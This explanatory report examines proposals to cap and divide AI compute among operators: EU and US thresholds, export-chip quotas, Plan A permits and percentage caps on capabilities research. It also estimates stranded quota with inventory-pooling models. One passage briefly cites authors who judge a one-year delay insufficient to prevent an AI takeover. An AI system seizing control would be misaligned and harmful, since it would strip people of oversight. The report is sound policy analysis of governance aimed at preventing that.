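# Dividing a limit on AI compute or capability among operators, and the quota that goes unused

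## What is an aggregate limit, and how does dividing it leave slack?

Training and running modern AI systems takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Since 2023, several researchers and organisations have proposed limits on how much compute may go into AI. An aggregate limit caps the total that all the operators it covers may use in a period, such as a quarter. An operator is whoever holds a share of that total, whether a company, a country, a data centre, or a team inside a company. The simplest way to divide the total is to give each operator a fixed quota, but operators rarely want exactly the amount they hold. One may end the quarter with half its quota unused while another has run out and stopped work, so total use falls below the limit even though someone wanted the rest. This slack can be seen as waste or as a welcome safety margin.

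### What the limit counts

"Compute" can mean several quantities, and a limit has to be defined in terms of one of them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, distinguishes the amount of computation from the speed of the hardware. The amount is measured in operations, usually floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). The paper compares the amount to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

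Another measure is the stock of chips an operator has. Chips differ in power, so analysts convert them into an equivalent number of one standard chip, most often Nvidia's H100, and report the total in "H100-equivalents". US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP). *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains TPP as a measure of how fast a chip performs operations. The TPP of many chips can be added up to measure a stock.

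The amount of computation equals the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the time available, and the average fraction of peak speed they achieve over that time. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A 90-day quarter has about 7.8 million seconds, so about 1,300 H100s at full speed would perform 10^25 FLOP in a quarter. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, and at 40% of it the same job needs about 3,200 chips. A limit on chips therefore does not fix the amount of computation, since an operator at its full quota may run its chips day and night or leave them in a warehouse.

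Under a limit on speed, an operator cannot save unused speed for later. An operator might want 50 units of computation in January, 50 in February and 200 in March. With a quota of 300 for the quarter, it can do all of this. With a quota of 100 for each month, it can do only 200 units, because the 100 it left unused in January and February do not carry over to March. A limit on FLOP/s is the extreme case, because a new period starts every second.

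AI compute is also split between training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters over huge quantities of data. Inference runs the finished model, for instance each time somebody asks a chatbot a question. One copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular model runs in many copies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) collects some company estimates of inference's share. Google put it at 60% of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021, Nvidia put it at 80 to 90% of the workload, and Amazon's cloud business put it at 90%. These estimates predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to today's split, but by any of them a limit on training alone would have missed most AI compute.

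The two have also become harder to separate. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point to models that use extra computation to reason while they answer, and to developers who use one model to write training data for the next. Anyone drafting a limit on training has to decide whether this computation counts. The study suggests counting all computation that contributes directly to a deployed model's parameters, and allowing exclusions only on clear criteria.

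### Thresholds do not cap the total

The best-known compute figures in AI law are thresholds, which are levels of compute for one model or one cluster of chips at which duties or a ban begin. Under the EU AI Act, as Erben and colleagues explain, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a similar threshold at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using such thresholds as a filter to identify what needs closer scrutiny.

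The Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to each model separately. A company could train a hundred models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, using ninety times the threshold in total, without any model reaching it. The company could also train a model above the threshold if it accepted the duties that follow. Even a ban on training models above 10^25 FLOP would not limit how many could be trained below it.

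A threshold gives a regulator nothing to divide, because one developer's training run doesn't reduce what the law permits another to do. Under an aggregate limit, each unit that one operator uses is unavailable to the others. Units that an operator holds but doesn't use therefore matter only under an aggregate limit.

### One limit, three operators

Suppose the limit is 900 units a quarter and a regulator gives three operators 300 each. A unit could be 10^24 FLOP or anything else. This quarter the operators want 450, 300 and 120 units.

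| Operator | Quota | Wants | Uses with fixed quotas | Uses with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 450 | 300 | 450 |
| B | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| C | 300 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 900 | 870 | 720 | 870 |

A has to stop 150 units short of its plans, B's plans match its quota exactly, and C leaves 180 units idle. Slack is the limit minus what the operators actually use, so here it is 900 − 720 = 180 units. The division caused only 150 units of this slack, which A would have used if the rules had allowed it. Those units are stranded quota, meaning slack that another operator wanted but was not allowed to use. The other 30 units are surplus, because no operator wanted them.

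Pooling is any arrangement that lets one operator use quota another leaves idle. C might sell or lend its spare units, or the regulator might move them. With any of these methods, the three operators use 870 units in total, and the surplus of 30 remains.

For the general case, write L for the limit, qᵢ for the quota of operator i, and dᵢ for its demand, meaning what it would use in the period if no quota stood in its way. Then:

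- use = Σ min(dᵢ, qᵢ)
- slack = L − use
- stranded quota = min(L, Σ dᵢ) − use
- surplus = L − min(L, Σ dᵢ)

The expression min(L, Σ dᵢ) is the most the group could use without breaking the limit, which is 870 in the example. If the quotas add up to exactly L, the stranded quota also equals the smaller of total unmet demand (150, all of it A's) and total unused quota (180, all of it C's). Quota is therefore stranded only when at least one operator wants more than its quota and at least one other wants less.

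How much of the slack is stranded depends on how much A wants. If A had wanted only 300, use would still be 720 and slack 180, but all the slack would be surplus and pooling would not increase use. If A had wanted 600, all 180 would be stranded. Pooling would then raise use to the full 900, and A would still be 120 short. If C had wanted its whole 300 while A wanted 450, there would be no slack, and A's shortage would come from the limit itself, not from how the regulator divided it.

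A regulator that sees only that operators used 720 units cannot tell the first two of these cases apart. It would also need to know demand, but an operator that wants a bigger quota has a reason to overstate its demand.

These formulas also count every unit equally, whatever its value. If A's extra work is far more valuable than C's current work, moving quota from C to A could be an improvement even in a quarter with no slack. Stranded quota therefore measures only permitted activity that never happens, which is narrower than economic loss.

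### Why compute

Compute attracts proposals of this kind because it is the most physical of the things AI development needs. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make it governable:

- **Detectable.** A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling.
- **Excludable.** Whoever holds the chips can cut other people off, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost.
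- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and measure their performance.
- **Concentrated in supply.** One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds.

They add that compute is rivalrous: two users cannot have the same capacity at the same moment.

Hardware is easier to monitor than the computing done on it. Finding a data centre does not reveal what is running inside, and Sastry and colleagues concede that the owner would have to monitor and report this, with some loss of privacy. They also note that methods for measuring training compute are not fully standardised. Erben and colleagues treat undeclared training runs as a separate verification problem from checking declared ones. An aggregate limit in chips would therefore be easier to police than one in FLOP, although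 FLOP is closer to what most people want to limit. Neither measure tracks capability for long, because better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level.

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute governance into visibility (knowing who is doing what), allocation (influencing who gets compute and for which projects) and enforcement (responding when somebody breaks the rules). Dividing an aggregate limit is a form of allocation, but it would be ineffective without the other two. Most of their examples of allocation involve providing compute, for instance to beneficial research, poorer countries or a joint international project.

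One of their examples does involve a ceiling, in which a government limits how much AI compute chipmakers can produce each year. They call this a crude "compute quota", but in this report's terms it is an aggregate limit on new supply that isn't divided into quotas. It would probably raise prices, which would most hurt those who already struggle to afford compute, and it would discourage investment in chip factories. It also wouldn't let a government choose who gets the chips, except by pricing some buyers out.

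As an alternative, Sastry and colleagues describe a "compute reserve", in which a public body buys most or all of the leading chips at market value, then resells them or rents out their capacity at a pace it controls. The body would hold a review every six months, after which it might fill only half of every order. This rule already divides a total, by cutting every order by the same proportion. The reserve could meanwhile use the withheld chips for less risky work such as graphics rendering. They disagree among themselves about which of these ideas, if any, would be desirable.

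### Whether any such limit is in force

No binding limit on the total compute used for AI appears to be in force anywhere as of late November 2026. Public reporting shows none, though a little-noticed national measure could exist. The closest measures are American export controls.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to a system of quotas. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), countries outside the circle of close allies could each buy up to the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 if their governments signed an agreement with the United States. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the legal figure, 790 million TPP per country. The quotas limited how many chips a country could buy, not how much it computed with them.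 ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that the government backed away from the rule in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect. A new rule of November 2026 formally rescinds it and, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), states that it "has never been enforced".

An explicit aggregate limit applies today to some exports of AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters seek case-by-case licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. Exporters must certify, among other things, that total shipments of the product there will be no more than 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia has sold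 two million H200s and assumes that 85% went to American customers, so it calculates that up to 850,000 could be sold in China.

This condition caps shipments to China, and the cap rises by one chip for every two sold in America. It applies to each product separately, so if AMD ships fewer MI325X chips to China than the condition allows, Nvidia gains no right to ship more H200s. The fixed quota in the example works the same way.

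The November 2026 rule returns to a threshold. According to the law firm Katten's summary, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company based in China or another restricted country. That is about 750 H100s, by a TechCrunch figure that The Vanguard USA repeats. The rule counts linked data centres together. A company that rented slightly less than the threshold from each of ten unlinked data centres would stay under it, and the rule doesn't limit the total that all companies from restricted countries rent.

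## Which proposals would limit AI compute, and how would each divide the limit?

No aggregate limit is in force, so the possible designs exist only as proposals, most of which limit something other than a total. Two draft treaties would cap the size of each training run. One is Andrea Miotti's, from 2023 and revised in 2025. The other is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

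Three more proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. AI 2040's *Plan A* (July 2026) describes an agreement between the United States, China and other countries under which companies need tradable permits for new chips and robots. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests requiring each American AI company to spend at least a set share of its compute on serving customers and another on safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) suggests capping the share of compute used for research that makes AI more capable.

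| Proposal | What it limits | Who holds the quota | Size of the limit | Can holders transfer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | Compute for any one training run | Nobody | A ceiling that countries agree on | No |
| MIRI's agreement | Compute for any one training run | Nobody | 10^24 FLOP | No |
| AI 2040 | Total production of AI chips and robots | Countries have caps, companies hold permits | Fourfold growth a year | Yes, by selling permits |
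| Lifland and colleagues | Share of compute left for other work | Each company | For example 5%, after minimums of 70% and 25% | No |
| Larsen and Dean | Share of compute for capabilities research | Each company | 15% | No |

Of the five, only Plan A has a total for somebody to divide.

### A ceiling on each training run

Under Miotti's draft, countries would ban training any AI system with more than an agreed amount of compute. He calls this a "global compute cap", but it limits each system separately rather than the worldwide total. MIRI's agreement would also limit each system, to 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the EU AI Act. About 320 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would reach that limit in three months.

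A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be far stricter than the EU's reporting duties, but like any threshold it would apply to each run separately, leaving a regulator no total to divide. A developer that stops at 4 × 10^23 FLOP leaves 6 × 10^23 unused, but this doesn't reduce what anyone else may use. Allowing the developer to sell the remainder would defeat the purpose of the ban, because the buyer could add it to its own 10^24 and train a larger model than the treaty permits. To limit the total as well, a treaty would need a second rule, such as a cap on how many runs each country may carry out or how many chips it may own.

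The AI Futures Project discusses a near-total halt called Plan S, and Larsen and Dean link to MIRI's agreement as a version of it. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes Plan S as a nearly complete pause of unspecified length. The reviewer doubts that a ban on AI research could slow progress tenfold without intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance, and expects Plan S to be less politically stable than Plan A because the economy would grow much more slowly. Both objections are to the severity of the halt. How to divide the limit among operators hardly comes up, because a regime that forbids almost all frontier work leaves little to divide.

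A ceiling on what a model can do, much like a ceiling on its training compute, gives developers no shared allowance to use up. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, proposes "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each threshold. OpenAI prefers to measure capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations.

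### Plan A: permits for chips and robots

Plan A is a story about a possible future, with policy supplements. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, and humanity delays building it until 2040. The six authors, who include Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, recommend the policies and use the story to predict what would happen if governments adopted them. The prices and growth rates below are therefore forecasts for a world that the authors don't expect by default.

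The LessWrong review quotes passages that describe the caps. The countries in the agreement confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, with monitoring similar to that of data centres, and let their total production of robots and compute grow at most fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Companies want so many more that permits, at around $200,000 for each robot, become "the expensive binding constraint" on how many robots there are.

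This cap slows the accumulation of compute but still allows a great deal of it, and is tight only compared with the explosive growth that Plan A predicts without a cap. At fourfold annual growth, production rises 64-fold in three years. The American allowance for 2032 is about 2,500 times the two million H200s that CNAS estimates Nvidia has sold (an H200 computes about as fast as an H100).

That worries some readers who favour a slowdown. The review quotes an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson that if the agreement collapsed after years of building, the countries would race towards superintelligence with far more hardware than they had at the start, and the race would be faster and more dangerous than if they had never signed. The reviewer is less sure, and thinks the danger depends mainly on how well people understand by then how to align AI (make it pursue the goals they intend),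 which the extra years should improve. The disagreement matters for the size of the cap, because a lower cap would leave less hardware for a race if the deal failed but would make the deal harder to stay in.

Accounts of the growth rate differ. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, describe countries "capping growth at one doubling per year" through cap-and-trade in compute. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year, which after three years gives a 64-fold increase rather than an eightfold one. The summary may be referring to the economy as a whole, since the same passage gives annual GDP growth of about 85%, which is close to a doubling. The table above uses the wording that the review quotes from the plan, which is more specific.

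#### How governments would issue the permits

In a cap-and-trade scheme, a regulator fixes a total, issues permits that add up to it, and lets the holders trade them. The regulator can sell the permits or give them away. Rodriguez and Cox report that proceeds from permit sales pay for a citizens' dividend in Plan A, so its governments must sell at least some of the permits. The dividend is a large part of the plan's appeal to voters, in a scenario where only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. The LessWrong review puts the dividend at $45,000 in 2032.

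The figures are roughly consistent. At $200,000 each, permits for 80 million robots would be worth $16 trillion, and paying $45,000 to each of some 340 million Americans would cost about $15 trillion. This only checks the scale, since it leaves out the compute permits and assumes the government sells every robot permit in that one year. The reviewer thinks $200,000 is lower than the plan's own assumptions imply.

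Selling permits also changes who gains from scarcity. Sastry and colleagues warned that a cap on chip production would raise chip prices, and under a cap alone the manufacturers would keep much of the increase. When companies must buy a permit as well, much of that money goes to the government. A company also has a strong reason to sell a robot permit it doesn't need, because keeping it means giving up about $200,000.

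The permit trade covers new chips, though, not their use. A company might buy permits for 100,000 H100-equivalents and then run the chips at half capacity while a competitor with no permits turns work away. The competitor could rent the spare capacity, but that would be an ordinary cloud deal with no permits involved.

Some other cap-and-trade proposals for AI have different aims. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, for instance, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) want to reward efficient AI to reduce its environmental costs and help academics and smaller companies compete.

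#### How the countries would split the total

Before companies can trade permits, the governments have to settle how much each country may produce. The quoted passage gives the United States its own cap, so the plan does divide the limit among countries. A growth rule could set that division automatically. If every country may make four times what it made last year, each keeps its starting share of production as long as all of them grow at the maximum rate.

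China and the United States would probably not accept the same starting point for the caps. The reviewer expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, and sees no Schelling point, an obvious outcome that both sides would settle on. An equal limit per head would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to caps based on each country's existing number of robots. For compute, their interests would be roughly reversed. American companies own more AI chips than Chinese companies do, but China has about four times as many people, so the United States would benefit from a limit based on existing stocks and China from one based on population. A deal might trade a concession on robots for one on compute, but that would link two difficult negotiations.

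The reviewer therefore suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two. The parties would also have to define a robot. The reviewer sees some risk that the cap becomes a partisan issue within the United States, with Democrats demanding a strict cap to protect jobs and Republicans demanding a loose one to create wealth.

National caps also limit how much trading can achieve. Suppose the United States had a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents and used all of it, while another country used only 3 billion of its 4 billion. If American companies could buy the other country's permits, they could use up to 1 billion more H100-equivalents. If permits were valid only in the country that issued them, that quota would go unused however well each national market worked. Governments concerned about the balance of power might prefer this, because it matters to them whether a chip is in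 their own territory or a rival's.

#### Consumer chips

A cap on AI chips leaves out the processors in games consoles and home computers, which somebody could in principle gather in large numbers to train AI. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains what Plan A would do if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to grow to about twice its current level. Governments might bring in cap-and-trade for this hardware, or require designs that don't work for AI training. They could also combine the two by capping only the ordinary chips and leaving the redesigned ones unlimited.

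The combination would waste less than a plain cap. A console maker that ran out of permits could switch to the redesigned chip and keep producing, so the cap would restrict only those who need chips that can train AI. The same idea could apply to other limits, because the more precisely a limit targets the dangerous use, the less it makes harmless activity compete for quota. But someone would have to design a chip that stays useless for training even if its owner tries to change that.

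### Shares of each company's compute

The proposals of August and November 2026 followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. Lifland and colleagues take pacing to mean controlling when AI systems above a given capability level appear in a country or the world. Plan A does this through an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues wanted measures that the United States could adopt on its own first, and they spent less than a week drawing up a list of options.

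The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute for external inference (serving customers). A looser option would require each company to use at least, say, 70% of its compute for external inference and at least 25% for "transparent" safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. A company with 2 million H100-equivalents could then use no more than 100,000 of them for research that it keeps to itself.

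"Transparent" means the company publishes all the code and outputs from that part of its compute, with limited exceptions. The proposal uses this test because auditors would otherwise have to decide which projects improve safety and which improve capability, and many do both. A company could still label capabilities research as safety work, but competitors could then read the results, and outsiders could spot a flagrant case.

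A minimum share can leave chips idle. Suppose the same company's customers want only 1.2 million H100-equivalents' worth of inference. If the 70% applies to the compute in use, the company may use at most 1.2 million ÷ 0.7, or about 1.7 million, and the remaining 290,000 or so sit idle. It could cut its prices until customers want more, or rent the spare chips to another company. Otherwise it has to do less research whenever its sales fall, even though the research is no more dangerous than before.

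As an alternative to the minimum shares, Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only once some months, perhaps nine, have passed since it finished training. The delay would apply equally to every company and create no quota.

#### The 15% cap

Larsen and Dean would limit capabilities research directly. They would count all compute that improves capabilities at all, even if the work also improves safety. This covers training more capable models, running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, and running inference that supports any of these. Each company would log its workloads, classify them and publish the share of compute in each category, counting chip-hours in a common unit such as H100-equivalents. An independent auditor would verify the disclosures.

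Their worked example shows a company before and after it shifts compute away from capabilities research:

| Use of the company's compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The website that accompanies the post, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), gives the capabilities share as 66% without pacing and 20% with it. The extra one or two points appear to be customer traffic that the company later uses to train its models, which Dean and Larsen also count towards capabilities. The released compute goes to the other three active uses roughly in proportion to their original size, and each grows to a little under three times its former share. The idle share stays the same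 because it consists of spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet running.

The company in the example would break the rule, because the example's 20% is higher than the 15% cap in the text. The two figures seem to have different purposes. The 20% is one setting on the chart's slider from "Faster" to "Slower", whereas the authors use 15% to estimate the cap's effect. They "roughly" estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The intelligence explosion is their term for the period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress runs away. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to put a more durable plan in place, such as Plan A or Plan S. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

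### Why a percentage is not an aggregate limit

Under a 15% cap, a company with 2 million H100-equivalents may use 300,000 of them for capabilities research. If it buys another 2 million, it may use 600,000. Whereas the aggregate limit L from the previous section is fixed in advance, the total permitted under a percentage cap p is p × ΣFᵢ, where Fᵢ is the fleet of company i, and it rises whenever any company buys chips.

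Because fleets keep growing, a cap set as a fixed percentage delays a company from reaching a given amount of research compute but doesn't prevent it. Going from 66% to 15% cuts a company's research compute by a factor of 4.4. If its fleet doubles every year, research compute returns to its original amount in a little over two years. If the fleet grows fourfold each year, that takes about 13 months. Larsen and Dean did not calculate their one-year delay this way, and research would still be behind where it would have been without the cap.

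A regulator could keep the total constant by lowering the percentage as fleets grow. For the company above, 7.5% of 4 million is again 300,000. Applying a single percentage to the whole industry would keep the industry's total constant, but a company that hadn't expanded would lose half its research allowance because its competitors had. Lifland and colleagues would instead adjust their minimum shares according to a combined measure of AI capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. This ties the rule to the progress they want to slow, and accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. However, companies could not know their future allowances, which would depend partly on how fast everyone else's models improve.

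A percentage cap on research compute also gives companies a reason to increase their total compute. In Larsen and Dean's example, idle chips count towards a company's total. If the cap did the same, a company with 2 million H100-equivalents could acquire a million more, leave them switched off, and use 150,000 more for research. Few companies would buy so many chips just for this. It would be cheaper to take over a business that mainly serves customers, because its chips would immediately add to the buyer's research allowance.

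The rule affects companies very differently depending on what they sell. A large company with hundreds of millions of users can easily find other work for 85% of its chips. A start-up with 50,000 H100-equivalents and no product yet could use only 7,500 for research and would have no customers to serve with the rest. Dean and Larsen include an appendix on how the rule could apply only to frontier companies, which would avoid the worst of these effects but would create a boundary that growing companies would prefer to stay below.

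#### The points a company does not use

Under a percentage cap, as under a fixed quota, a company cannot pass its unused allowance to a competitor. Suppose company X has 2 million H100-equivalents, company Y has 1 million, and each wants to use 200,000 for capabilities research. The 15% cap allows X 300,000 and Y 150,000, so X leaves 100,000 unused while Y is 50,000 short. Together they want 400,000, which is 13.3% of their combined fleet, so both could do everything they planned if the cap applied to them jointly.

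Refusing this transfer is wasteful if the regulator is concerned with total compute, but it may not be if the concern is the pace of AI progress, because the speed of the frontier depends heavily on the largest research programme as well as on the combined work of all companies. If ten companies held allowances of 300,000 each and could trade freely, one might buy most of the 3 million and run a larger programme than the original rule allowed any company to run. The total would be the same, but the frontier would probably move faster. Plan A can allow trading more easily because it would also make AI research public, which would give dozens of companies the means to catch up with the leader.

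The choice between a percentage for each company and a tradable total depends partly on the danger that the limit addresses. If harm grows with the overall amount of AI activity, it makes little difference which company uses a unit of quota. If harm comes from whichever company is furthest ahead, a rule against transfers helps, although the percentage cap restrains that company imperfectly because the biggest fleet gets the biggest allowance.

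### The case for company shares, and doubts about pacing

Larsen and Dean argue that any measure that slows AI development has to reduce an input, such as compute or labour, or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. Whichever measure a government chose, companies could follow the rule on some of their compute and hide or misreport the rest, so auditors would need to know where the compute goes. They add that companies could start voluntarily. Competitors and the public could trust a company that says it is limiting its pace if an auditor had checked its figures, and a later law could build on methods that companies had tested.

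These arguments support limits on compute in general, including a fixed total. The advantages specific to a percentage are mostly practical. A regulator can set one without knowing how many chips exist in the world, and nobody has to negotiate how to divide a total. A single company can adopt a percentage on its own, which it could not meaningfully do with an aggregate limit. Its business can also keep expanding, since new chips may go to customers. These same features let the total grow, so a government could hardly keep all of them and also have a firm ceiling.

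Lifland and colleagues think a direct ceiling on the risk that companies create would be better in principle than any rule about compute. They would introduce it last because it needs more preparation, and because risk assessments are subjective, which leaves more room for government malice or incompetence. In response to the worry that a purely American rule would let China overtake, they argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. The rule still wouldn't cover Chinese compute, and they want to move to international pacing as early as possible.

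Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, are less sure that governments should pace AI at all. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), they and their colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much this would accelerate AI or whether it would create severe risks. They also worry that governments would regulate badly. They still recommend preparing now, partly because the dangers could be serious and partly because a political backlash might otherwise produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

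If pacing became necessary, Fist and colleagues would first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once AI crossed a threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. As with the AI Futures Project's percentages, compute would move between activities inside a company, never between companies. The two proposals differ mainly in timing and scope. Larsen and Dean would cap nearly all capabilities research from January 2027, while Fist and colleagues would wait until a threshold was crossed and then target a narrower set of activities.

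Two of their conditions for any intervention affect how a government could divide a limit. The intervention should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries, or create a regulatory apparatus open to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. An agency that hands out permits worth trillions of dollars would have trouble meeting the second condition. A flat percentage would give officials fewer favours to hand out, but they would still decide what counts as capabilities research. At 15% of a large fleet, that decision could be worth a great deal to a company.

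## How much of a divided limit goes unused?

Nobody appears to have estimated how much compute an AI quota system would strand, but operations researchers have studied the same problem in warehouses for decades. A seller must decide how much stock to put in each warehouse before customers order, and afterwards one warehouse may have goods left over while another has run out. Fafe and Goyal (2026), in *Multi-location Newsvendor*, write S for the total stock left over and E for the total orders that local stock could not fill. The seller then does best by moving min{S, E} units between warehouses. With quota in place of stock, min{S, E} is the stranded quota from the first section.

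The amount of quota that goes unused depends on how far demand differs from the quotas, whether operators run short at the same time, how big a single training run is, and how soon quota expires. All quantities in "units" below are illustrations, not forecasts.

### Uncertain demand

Suppose nine operators each have a quota of 100 units a quarter and each want 100 units on average. Each operator's demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 30 units, so it wants between 70 and 130 units in about two quarters out of three. Each operator's demand is independent of the others'. Although the regulator has judged every average correctly, each operator is as likely to want more than its quota as less in any given quarter.

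Normally distributed demand exceeds its mean by an average of 0.399 standard deviations, counting quarters below the mean as zero. The nine operators therefore have 0.399 × 9 × 30 = 107.7 units of unmet demand in an average quarter. If they share a limit of 900 instead, only their total demand matters. High demand from some operators partly offsets low demand from others, so the standard deviation of the total is 30 × √9 = 90, not 270. Average unmet demand falls to 0.399 × 90 = 35.9 units. The difference of 71.8 units, or 8% of the limit, is stranded quota.

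For n operators with standard deviation s:

- average unmet demand with separate quotas = 0.399 × n × s
- average unmet demand with a shared limit = 0.399 × √n × s
- average stranded quota = 0.399 × (n − √n) × s

The square-root rule comes from Eppen's *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem* (1979), which compares separate stores with a central one. Eppen found that when demands are identical and uncorrelated, the cost of leftover stock and missed sales at a central store grows only with the square root of the number of demands it serves. Eppen's seller can choose how much to stock, while a regulator's limit is fixed, but the rule carries over exactly here because the quotas equal average demand, which is what the seller would stock if a leftover unit cost as much as a missed sale.

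Dividing the limit among more operators leaves more of it unused, but each additional operator adds less. If the standard deviation of each operator's demand is 30% of its mean, two operators leave 3.5% of the limit unused, nine leave 8%, and a hundred leave 10.8%. The share never exceeds 12%, however many operators there are. Small operators' demand probably varies more relative to its size, which would widen the gap between a limit divided among a few countries and one divided among many data centres.

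The amount of stranded quota also depends on the assumption that demand follows a bell curve. If each operator instead wants 90 units in nine quarters out of ten and 190 in the tenth, when it trains a new model, the mean is still 100 and the standard deviation still 30, but the average stranded quota drops from 71.8 units to 46.1, or 5% of the limit. In 39% of quarters no operator trains, so nobody wants the spare units and they count as surplus rather than stranded quota. Fafe and Goyal cite earlier work showing that more variable demand does not always increase the gain from pooling. In *A Copula Approach to Inventory Pooling Problems with Newsvendor Products*, Aydın, Guler and Kayış (2012) write that most studies of linked demands had assumed normal distributions, although real demand for products is neither identical nor independent.

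Pooling would also recover less than the full 71.8 units if transfers were expensive. In Fafe and Goyal's model, only the total stock matters when transport is free, but when transport costs are high enough, each warehouse is stocked as if it were alone. Their method cut average costs by 20% to 53% compared with independent stocking, mostly because the seller could hold less stock. These percentages don't apply to quotas, because a fixed limit doesn't allow that saving.

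### Demand that rises and falls together

If operators' demand rises and falls together, it is rarer for one to have spare quota while another is short. With a correlation of ρ between every pair of operators, the standard deviation of total demand is s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ). For the nine operators:

| Correlation | Unmet demand, separate quotas | Unmet demand, shared limit | Stranded quota | Share of the limit |
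|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107.7 | 35.9 | 71.8 | 8.0% |
| 0.2 | 107.7 | 57.9 | 49.8 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 107.7 | 80.3 | 27.4 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 107.7 | 107.7 | 0 | 0% |

With perfect correlation, the nine operators are all over their quotas or all under them in any quarter, so no operator has spare quota when another needs it.

AI developers' demand for compute is clearly growing together. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. But a regulator who expected this growth could build it into the quotas, and then only forecast errors would leave quota unused. Two developers can grow at similar rates for years while one falls short of its forecast, leaving quota unused, and the other exceeds its forecast.

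Some evidence suggests that errors in forecasting demand differ between companies. In an April 2026 memo described in Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, OpenAI told investors that it had added capacity fast enough to keep up, while Anthropic had underestimated how quickly demand would arrive. This account comes from a rival with an interest in persuading investors. If it is accurate, quotas based on each company's own forecasts would have been too small for Anthropic and about right for OpenAI.

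A single correlation also may not show whether demands move together mainly when they are high or mainly when they are low. Aydın and colleagues compare pairs of demands that have the same overall dependence but differ in this way. For example, a new kind of product might leave every developer short of quota at once, while their slow quarters come at different times. Quota would then rarely go unused in a boom, but often would in ordinary quarters.

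### How tight the limit is

Quota is stranded when one operator leaves it unused while another wants more than its own quota. None is stranded when every operator wants more than its quota, or when no operator does, so the stranded amount is largest between these cases, when the limit roughly equals total demand.

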